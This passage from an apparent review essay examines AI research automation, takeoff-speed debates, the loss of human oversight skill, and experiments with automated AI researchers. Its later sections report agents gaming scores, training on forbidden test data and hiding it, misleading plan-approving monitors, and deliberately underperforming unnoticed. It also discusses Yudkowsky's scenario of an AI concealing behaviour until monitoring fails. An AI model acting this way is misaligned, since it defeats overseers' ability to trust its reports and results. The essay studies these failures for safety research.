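*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks, which take less work than producing the answer, from unbounded ones, which require deep competence. Putting a proposed solution back into an equation takes little skill, but judging a long proof takes much of the knowledge needed to write one. In AI research, it is easy to confirm that a faster program gives the same output as the old one, but much harder to decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

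AI tools do not automatically make up for lost skill. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance did not improve people's understanding of code. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used AI on mathematics problems did worse once they lost access to it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) concludes that human supervisors help only if they can see what is happening without relying on the system.

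Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight becomes an empty procedure when a person's understanding falls below a minimum level, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can test whether an output is sound as well as plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop the work and call for help. Strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for the lack of another. To meet the threshold, a software engineer needs to know what assumptions a system relies on and how it can fail, but does not need to remember programming syntax.

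Proponents expect failure to be abrupt because AI assistance hides the loss of human understanding. In routine work, the tests pass and the results look fine whether or not anyone understands them. The loss becomes apparent when something unusual happens and people can't work out which assumption was wrong. More reliable AI may make this worse, since rare failures give people less practice. At the invented company, a falling defect rate would make the volume of work manageable, but it could also leave staff less able to deal with the defects that remain.

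Lin and colleagues argue for the threshold but do not measure where it lies. Much of the abruptness they describe could come from how people discover the loss of skill. A team might be able to diagnose 95% of serious failures this year, 80% next year and 60% the year after. Its skill declines steadily, but if serious failures happen only once a year, its record may stay perfect until the third year and then suddenly look terrible. Lin and colleagues recommend regular drills without AI help, such as diagnosing a planted bug, which would reveal the decline while the company still had time to retrain people.

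A true discontinuity is possible where few people hold the knowledge. If four engineers understand how a company spreads training over thousands of chips, the company is vulnerable but can still cope after three leave, and it loses that ability when the fourth does. Staff freed by automation could prevent this by spending some of their time learning one another's systems, provided managers count that time as work.

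### Flaws that reach the next model

Bodkin and colleagues note that once a flaw has passed into a trained model, removing it requires retraining, and the company may not be able to detect it at all.

The inheritance of flaws from one model to the next also has a threshold. Suppose that each new model introduces ten undetected flaws and inherits others from its predecessor. If it inherits 95 flaws for every 100 in its predecessor, the total levels off at 200. If flawed models are worse at checking their successors, so that every 100 flaws lead to 105 in the next model, the total grows without limit. These two paths are hard to tell apart early on, with totals of about 80 and 126 after ten models. Crossing the threshold changes the long-run total without producing a visible jump, and the ratio of inherited flaws to existing ones is hard to measure because nobody has found the flaws.

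A company can interrupt the process by testing each successor thoroughly, or by returning to an older model if it finds a serious flaw. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will want to replace each automated researcher as soon as they have a better one, which would leave little time for testing. Returning to an older model also requires knowing which version was still sound. Lermen argues that a strongly superhuman system with the wrong goals could prevent its own replacement, but this assumes abilities far beyond what the other premises require.

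### Fewer insiders and late outsiders

A large research staff acts as a safeguard because any member can object, refuse or report what is happening. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that with far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide, with few checks, whether to develop dangerous capabilities. According to Stix and colleagues, limiting access to internal systems to a small group leaves fewer people who could misuse them, but also fewer who know enough to object.

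If each employee independently had a 1% chance of reporting a serious abuse, a company with 500 employees would have a 99% chance that someone would report it. The chance would be 95% with 300 employees, 39% with 50, and 5% with five. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. As staff are cut, the chance of a report falls smoothly but slowly at first, so early cuts may seem harmless. Detailed logs could replace some of the lost witnesses, as long as the people in charge cannot alter them.

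Outsiders depend on what companies release or disclose. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. They also consider a company whose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, until automation raises the rate to nine times. With a six-month delay, outsiders would not see a 1.7-fold improvement at the slower rate, or a threefold one at the faster rate. Software improvements need no new data centres, so anyone watching only for construction or chip purchases would miss them.

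The law does little to shorten the delay. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system externally, so steady progress inside the company can still look like a sudden jump to a regulator.

Companies have become somewhat more open since Stix and colleagues wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much AI contributes to their research, and both have committed to giving outside auditors access. Bodkin and colleagues observe that none of the published figures measures whether staff understand the work.

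### What the last human step holds back

Most of these problems don't depend on how close automation is to completion. The hypothetical company reaches the limit of review in month 8 whether AI systems do 60% or 99% of its research. Completion matters because output could surge once AI systems take over the last human tasks limiting it.

Reading the results may be the last task left to humans. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company facing this bottleneck must either slow its research to the speed of its reviewers or let some work through unread, and oversight can fall in a single step if the company stops requiring people to read everything.

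Keeping the requirement avoids that step but slows the work. The invented company's output would stop growing in month 8, at 20,000 contributions a day. By month 20, a competitor that had dropped the requirement would be producing eight times as much.

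## The argument that risk grows gradually, and the historical record

A company that uses AI-written work without reading it will soon see some of the consequences, such as crashed training runs and results that nobody can reproduce. On the adaptation view, failures like these come early, while they still do little damage, and companies and governments tighten their checks in response, so safeguards grow along with capability. On the accumulation view, there is also no sudden break, but many small harms and losses of human control could add up to a catastrophe without any decisive moment at which people would know to stop.

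### Growth history and the lone project

Hanson and Yudkowsky (2008), in *AI Go Foom*, debated whether a single AI project could overtake the rest of the world within days. Hanson, an economist, based his forecast for the next great innovation on the history of growth, which sped up by a roughly similar factor with the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. By Yudkowsky's account, this forecast meant a world economy that doubles every month. Hanson therefore expected rapid change, but he doubted that one small team could pull far ahead of everyone else.

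Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, thought past growth was a poor guide because scientists had built on earlier discoveries with brains that had hardly changed. An AI system able to rewrite itself would also increase its own ability to make further improvements. He expected such a system to achieve almost nothing below some threshold of ability and to improve explosively above it.

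Hanson argued that if changes to the improving process matter most, writing and science should have set off the great accelerations of the past. He thought farming more plausibly led to writing than the other way round, and that scientific thinking had appeared in many places before industry without much effect. Yudkowsky replied that population and production are bad measures of how fast designs improve. For example, wolves that hunt 20% better but burn 10% more energy may end up fewer in number. Hanson answered that a theory with no usable link to the historical record deserves little confidence. Economists have since supplied part of that link by estimating the returns to research effort, r, which are a measurable version of Yudkowsky's threshold, but the estimates are too uncertain to settle the argument.

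In a 2017 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that ordinary institutions could cope. Firms and states are already smarter and more powerful than most individuals, yet people keep them in check with law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving each internal decision. An organisation that loses control of its AI suffers losses itself, so it has reason to be careful. These controls would fail if one small project became more capable than the rest of the world within months. Hanson doubts this will happen. In another post, he argues that if AI resembles earlier software, many teams will build it while sharing much of what they learn, and none will be very far in front.

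The claim that risk would rise sharply does not depend on a lone project, though. A large company whose staff can no longer judge their own research could lose control while its competitors are in the same position. Its incentive to be careful helps only if it can tell that something is wrong, and courts and politicians can respond only to problems they learn about. Hanson's argument counts against one system taking over the world, but much less against an oversight gap across the industry.

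### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that people build a worse version of a thing before the best version, and that a slightly worse AI would be almost as useful. If someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on an AI that transformed the world without being able to take it over. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it.

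A takeoff that is "slow" in this sense would still bring upheaval. At 3% growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double; doubling in four years requires 19% growth a year. If doubling times shrink by a constant proportion, a takeoff counts as fast only when each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before. In the 17-month intelligence explosion that Chan, Winter and colleagues work through, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If world output followed the same pattern, the takeoff would count as slow.

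AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same ratio to estimates of world output since prehistory. It finds two apparent exceptions, both before 3000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution was gradual by this measure. In one, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. The other coincides with the beginning of agriculture, a period for which the data are sparse.

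When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay, Yudkowsky rejected its central step. He accepts that a slightly worse AI will exist first but denies that it will have nearly the same effect. He gives three examples. The first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. Chimpanzees have most of the brain structures that humans have but far less than a tenth of the human impact on the world. Christiano answers the last example by saying that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. Yudkowsky replies that the example still proves that designs can differ slightly and have very different effects, since a small change to a brain made a huge range of new tasks possible.

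He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases, on average, some number of new ones, called the multiplication factor. He points out that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to very different results. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after 10,000 generations a factor of 0.999 leaves none, while a factor of 1.001 leaves about 22 million.

The comparison is right about the threshold but leaves out time. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, while generations of AI models have so far lasted months. At three months per generation, the two reactions would stand at 961 and 1,041 neutrons after ten years, or 40 generations. For years, an AI feedback loop that barely sustains itself would look much like one that falls just short. A sudden break requires the loop to become much stronger at once, or the generations to become much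 shorter. Yudkowsky sketches a scenario with both, in which a company sets an AI to work on its own design, likes the result and gives it ten times the computing power.

Yudkowsky also describes a sudden change in behaviour that needs no large gain in ability. An AI system that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it. That reason disappears once the system is sure it can hide everything, so a small improvement in concealment would change its behaviour completely. This bears more directly on oversight than his other replies do, because years of good conduct under monitoring would be weak evidence of how the system would behave once monitoring fails. The argument depends on the system having goals its operators would reject and planning around their checks, and growth curves cannot show whether it does.

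Christiano argues for a gradual takeoff, but he puts the probability of a fast one at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano treats smooth progress as the normal case. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020), the research group AI Impacts examined how common smooth progress is by studying 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs.

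AI Impacts (2019) looked for cases by asking for examples on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt-looking graphs. This produced about ninety suggestions, of which around fifty remained unexamined or unfinished.

For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach it, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The group counted jumps of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump a real departure from it.

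The 38 trends studied contained 88 discontinuities. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons. Twelve of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity.

Because the researchers searched for jumps, 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Estimating the odds for AI from it is harder still. Large, robust jumps occurred about once in a thousand years in an average trend, which suggests a chance of about 1% per decade. But they also accounted for 14% of all progress in an average trend. If AI research made a century of ordinary progress in a few years, the share of progress would be the better guide, and the 1% figure would be far too low.

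Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others.

| What the trend measures | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Of which 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| A technical feature, such as the brightness of a light source | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

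The third row fits Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, that progress is smooth in whatever people are trying hardest to improve. However, the row is based on only six trends, and the table includes jumps from trends too unclear to count as robust. The row is also less reassuring about oversight than about capability. Companies work hard to make AI systems better at research, but nobody is trying to make them better at evading their monitors. That ability would be a side effect, more like the features in the first row.

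*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the transatlantic speed record jumped by sixteen years of aeroplane improvement at once. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. AI systems could similarly get faster at parts of a research project for years, with the whole project speeding up abruptly only when they took over the last human step. Grace notes that anyone watching the speed of rockets could have foreseen the jump that intercontinental missiles later caused. A regulator who tracks AI performance on the parts of a research project could also foresee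 the abrupt speed-up.

The size of a jump depends on the measure used and the trend it is compared with. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they did not clearly make explosions cheaper. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that steepens towards infinity, which fits the warship data better. That curve reaches infinite ship size in the late 1860s, but apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

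Sharp changes of slope also occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly and recommends checking it. If it holds for AI, a surprisingly good model would be a reason to expect further fast progress. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps, but the image data covered only two earlier years.

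### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect society's pace of adoption to limit the effects of AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal while people remained in charge. After a method is invented, companies still have to build products and people have to reorganise their work around them. Narayanan told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that recursive self-improvement would be no exception. He pointed out that, before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used its reasoning models on a given day.

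A year later, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. A reply to the original essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people wish it were true. It argues that superintelligent AI would change the world far more than normal technologies have.

Slow adoption may protect hospitals and courts, but it does little to protect against risks inside an AI company. The company's own researchers are the users, they need no regulator's permission, and they can switch to a better model as soon as it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies least to research automation. It applies better to the damage a badly supervised system could do outside the company, because much of that damage depends on how much power other institutions have given the system.

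### What counts as recursion

Dean Ball thinks people confuse two kinds of recursion. His post *Iron Makes Iron*, published in November 2026 in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, defines weak recursion as the use of a technology to make more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor on its own, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. The evaluation organisation METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Ball considers this weak recursion, since people probably still specify the tasks.

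Ball argues, in a personal capacity, against a ban on using AI to improve AI. He works at OpenAI, which would lose from such a ban. But he opposes letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight, and he supports laws worldwide to prevent it. He accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress than ever over the next year or so and make leading systems more dangerous.

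He and the sharp-rise camp thus fear the same thing, but his distinction gives no way to notice when a company moves from weak recursion to strong. If a person set the goal and AI systems shaped every later decision, the research would still count as weak recursion by his definition. Acceleration also does not depend on who sets the goal. In the growth models, research can speed up explosively while people choose every objective, as long as AI systems do the work.

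Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts the concept of recursive self-improvement. Developers have recently improved their models by rewarding answers that software can check, which works well for code and mathematics. Better scores on such tasks do not show that a model can choose a research question or abandon a failing approach. Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Agents that share the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, much as a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker until only noise remains. To keep improving, they would need varied input and a signal good enough to replace human judgement at each step.

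An AI company, however, gets new information from experiments, data and its remaining staff, so it is not a closed loop. Faster coding can also speed up research, even if the tasks that software cannot check eventually hold it back. Where Salvaggio is right about convergence, progress would be slower but automated checking would be worse, because similar reviewers miss the same errors.

### Harm without a decisive moment

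*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption each do limited harm. Together they gradually wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse, which may be sudden.

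Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence gradually, without a collapse. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, and strikes, votes and purchases have less effect. No AI system would have to plot against people for this to happen. Something similar could occur within an AI company, since researchers who object to a decision have influence only as long as the company needs them.

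Someone on the adaptation side might answer that voters and customers will push back once they notice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the means of pushing back also weaken. Those who expect a sharp rise in risk can accept this whole account and still consider it secondary, because they expect an intelligence explosion to arrive before such slow changes are complete. In his 2017 post, Hanson observes that every generation gradually loses control of the world to the next, and he is not convinced that preventing this is worth the effort.

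### Shared predictions and rival ones

Some of these disputes are about terminology. Astral Codex Ten describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. People have called this a slow takeoff because capabilities rise without a jump, but the rise is so steep that a legislature that needs five years to pass a law would be no better prepared for it than for a sudden jump. "Recursive self-improvement" causes similar confusion, since Ord and Anthropic use it in different senses.

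Christiano expects growth in world output to reach 19% a year well before the most powerful systems arrive. Yudkowsky expects it to stay on trend until then, because regulation and slow institutions will keep AI out of most of the economy. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that the doubling test can mislead. Suppose the AI-driven part of the economy quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3%. When total output begins to double within a year, AI accounts for a third of it, up from 0.2% four years earlier. Output has grown by only 67% over those four years, so the test counts this as a fast takeoff even though the AI-driven part grew at a constant rate.

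Evidence from inside AI companies would come sooner. If safeguards keep pace with capability, serious failures should first appear in minor forms, and the share that companies catch should not fall as automation spreads. Yudkowsky expects companies to misread the early signs, for instance by praising a system for avoiding whatever its operators would object to. Hanson's position implies that leading companies will stay close together, so it would be weakened if one company pulled steadily away from the rest. A single release is weak evidence for any of these views. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people.

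People could gradually lose influence, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, while incidents stayed rare and companies stayed evenly matched, so none of these measurements would detect the loss. Detecting it would require records of how often staff overrule an AI system's recommendations and whether the company could still operate if staff refused to work with the system.

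## Experiments on AI researchers and on the people who supervise them

Experimenters can test parts of both claims on a small scale. They have studied which research tasks AI agents (language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) can do without help, how much AI speeds people up, and how well people check work they did not do. So far, agents do well on research problems that a computer can score, but much worse when they have to judge for themselves what would count as an answer.

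### Research with a score to improve

Post-training turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small raw model, one test to improve it on, and ten hours on a single graphics processor, with no training data or starter code. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score across four models and seven tests from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of these models scored 51.1%.

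Much of the agents' gain may have come from fixing the format of the answers. The raw models reached 18.1% with no further training when the prompt included a few worked examples. On narrow targets, though, agents sometimes beat professionals. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's version scored 67%. Google had trained its version for many uses, while the agent only had to improve the score on this test.

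These scores date from March 2026 and were already rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored only 9.9% about six months before Opus 4.6. *TrainExplorer* (2026) runs newer agents on the same tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several later systems that improved results by giving the agent's work more structure.

Agents have also worked on safety problems. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes the Anthropic project that Lermen cites, in which nine Opus 4.6 agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days,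 for about $18,000.

This result is hard to interpret partly because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct labels. Others trained many copies from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. The best method did work on math and coding data that the agents had not used to develop it. But when the researchers tried another high-scoring method on a production model, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

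In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained a small model for about half an hour at a time, saw its score and tried again. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

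For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they came up with 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. Only the agents could revise a method after seeing its score. Their result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved safety and passed a check on general abilities, which left the agents little to beat. That check was also lenient. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, but the test was too small for these drops to count as failing the check.

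In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This supports the hope that safety research can keep up, at least for failures that already have a test. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit, so the score is weak evidence about problems the audit would miss. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only during days of work, because testing each attempted fix would require a long run.

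The two safety projects had different results on whether people still need to set the direction. Wen and colleagues found that agents made faster progress when each started from a different broad direction, and that they otherwise converged on a few ideas. In the later project, starting agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference. Better models may have made human guidance unnecessary, but the problems and the kind of guidance also changed between the two projects.

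### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

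The agents handled the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and then argued that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

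Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions and may have preferred their approach. The team includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, and it discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Kirgis and colleagues tried to guard against their own bias by publishing the reviews and collecting predictions in advance. They also repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same way, though it used up its model budget in just over two days. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model.

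Opus 4.8 did the research both here and in the project on ten alignment failures, so a difference between models cannot explain the contrast. The agents working on alignment failures got a score after every short training run and could see on a shared leaderboard which ideas worked. The agents working on the unpublished papers had to decide for themselves whether a failed test meant the idea was wrong or the test was too small.

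A lot therefore depends on how much AI research comes with a usable score, which Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If the judgement needed for research without one turns out to be among the last tasks holding progress back, and extra staff cannot speed it up, an AI system that learned that judgement could cause a late surge in research progress.

In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested AI on open-ended research by submitting three AI-written papers to a 2025 conference workshop. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper scored above the workshop's usual bar for acceptance. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so if each paper had an independent 70% chance, at least one of the three would get in 97% of the time. The team had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage.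 They judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. The models used are now well out of date.

### Whether AI speeds people up

Agents that cannot finish a project alone may still make researchers faster. From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers did each task either with or without AI, assigned at random. They took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Many people took this as evidence against fast automation, but the tools it tested are now more than a year old.

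METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took about 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty.

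Leaving a task out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. A hypothetical developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and 4% less time with AI, plus one task that takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. Over all nine tasks, AI cuts the total from 60 hours to about 40, a saving of 33%. If she leaves the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is 4%.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, and probably by more than the raw results suggest. METR bases this judgement partly on interviews and does not quantify it. Timing individual tasks has also become harder, because developers often work on something else while an agent runs.

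Even a reliable figure for the speedup in coding would not show how much faster AI research as a whole had become, and neither do the much larger gains that company staff report. As automation increases, it will probably get harder to find people willing to work without AI. Trials that need these people as a comparison group will therefore become less informative as automation approaches the level where the two camps disagree most.

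### Whether people can still supervise

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI did not make the developers significantly faster on average, and that it impaired their understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, skills that a supervisor needs. Because the developers were learning something new, the experiments are better evidence about a company's recruits, or about staff facing a new system, than about experts whose existing skills might fade.

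Some of this loss may be avoidable. Bodkin and colleagues also cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked automated advice more carefully. A company could make a named person accountable for each experiment, although this would not give that person more time to check it.

AI reviewers could save time. Lu and colleagues built one and compared its verdicts with real conference decisions. It matched the accuracy of human reviewers, at 66% when accepted and rejected papers count equally, but made the opposite kind of mistake.

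| | Human reviewers | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers that should have been rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Rejected papers that should have been accepted | 52% | 17% |

The two columns come from different conferences, and "should" only means that the paper's official decision, or a second committee's decision in the human case, was the opposite. Still, the top row matters most for catching bad research, and the AI reviewer did no better there than a coin toss. A stricter setting would let less bad work through but reject more good work. Replacing human reviewers with this system because the two were equally accurate would let three times as much poor research through.

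The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But they listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. One lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Since both papers were bad, the experiment could not show whether the stricter reviewers could tell good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper.

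Reviewers also have to catch agents that break rules, sometimes deliberately. Rank and colleagues forbade agents from training on the test questions, but an AI judge flagged Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, for doing so in 12 of 84 runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed functions in copied questions, apparently to hide where they came from. Another agent acknowledged a rule against using a paid service to generate data, then broke it hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its working memory.

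In the project on ten alignment failures, automated monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that approved its plans. None of the 39 was among the methods the researchers reported. The monitor that approved the code and the one that confirmed cheating both ran on Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they could have shared its blind spots. Kirgis and colleagues, who read the logs themselves, found no significant cheating. The studies used different rules and checks, and their counts include only the cheating that was detected, so the lower rates do not show that agents have become more honest.

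Rank and colleagues also cite Gasteiger and others (2025), in which models deliberately did poor work on machine-learning experiments without monitors noticing. This is more worrying for oversight than copying test questions, which leaves traces in the code.

Detecting a problem also helps little if nobody acts on it in time. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for work that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents noticed and complained, and one sent the organisers a report with a proposed fix. What remained of the contest had collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the shortcut, before the organisers read the complaints.

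This was a single simulation in an isolated system, and Frontier's account is an analyst's commentary, so it is thin evidence about how often such failures would happen in a company. But it does separate detecting a problem from responding to it, which discussions of monitoring often merge. The agents detected the problem and reported it correctly, which is encouraging for automated oversight, but no person read the reports and no automatic rule stopped the contest. Faster reading would help only if people could respond within minutes, so a company in this position would need software that pauses the work when enough warnings arrive, even though false alarms would sometimes pause it too.

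Agents that communicate can spread bad methods as well as good ones, but stopping them from communicating would also make their research less effective. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared their findings, the agents achieved 17% of the possible safety improvement on sycophancy, down from about 23%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

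### An experiment that varies the level of automation

Each of these experiments either tests one level of automation or compares work with AI to work without it. None measures how oversight changes as AI does a larger share of the work, so none could have detected a threshold. Comparing results across studies cannot reveal one either, because the tasks, models and people all differ.

A better experiment would randomly assign teams to several levels of automation on the same research task. At the lowest level, people would design the experiments and AI would write half of the code. At successively higher levels, AI would also write the rest of the code, do the analysis, and choose what to try next. The organisers would plant faults in the work, such as leaked test data or a sabotaged training script, and record how many each team found. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose a related exercise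 for companies, in which an AI system tries to subvert research to test whether the company's oversight catches the attempt.

The table gives invented results for two possible worlds.

| Share of the work done by AI | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found if oversight declines gradually | 90% | 82% | 74% | 72% | 70% |
| Faults found if oversight has a threshold | 90% | 82% | 74% | 45% | 40% |

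The two rows are identical up to 90%, so most of the teams should work at the highest levels. With 100 planted faults at each level, the organisers could easily detect the fall from 74% to 45%. They could miss a fall of less than about 12 points, or a larger one if some teams were much better than others.

The experiment should also separate the effect of the amount of work from the effect of people's understanding of it. Half of the teams at each level of automation would receive as much output as the AI system could produce, and the other half a fixed amount. If only the first half missed more faults at high automation, the cause would be volume, and more reviewers or better sampling could help. If both halves did, the teams would probably be losing their understanding of the research. Interviewing team members without letting them use AI, as in the comprehension audits that Bodkin and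 colleagues propose, could check this directly. Skills may take months to fade, so the experiment would need to run for at least that long.

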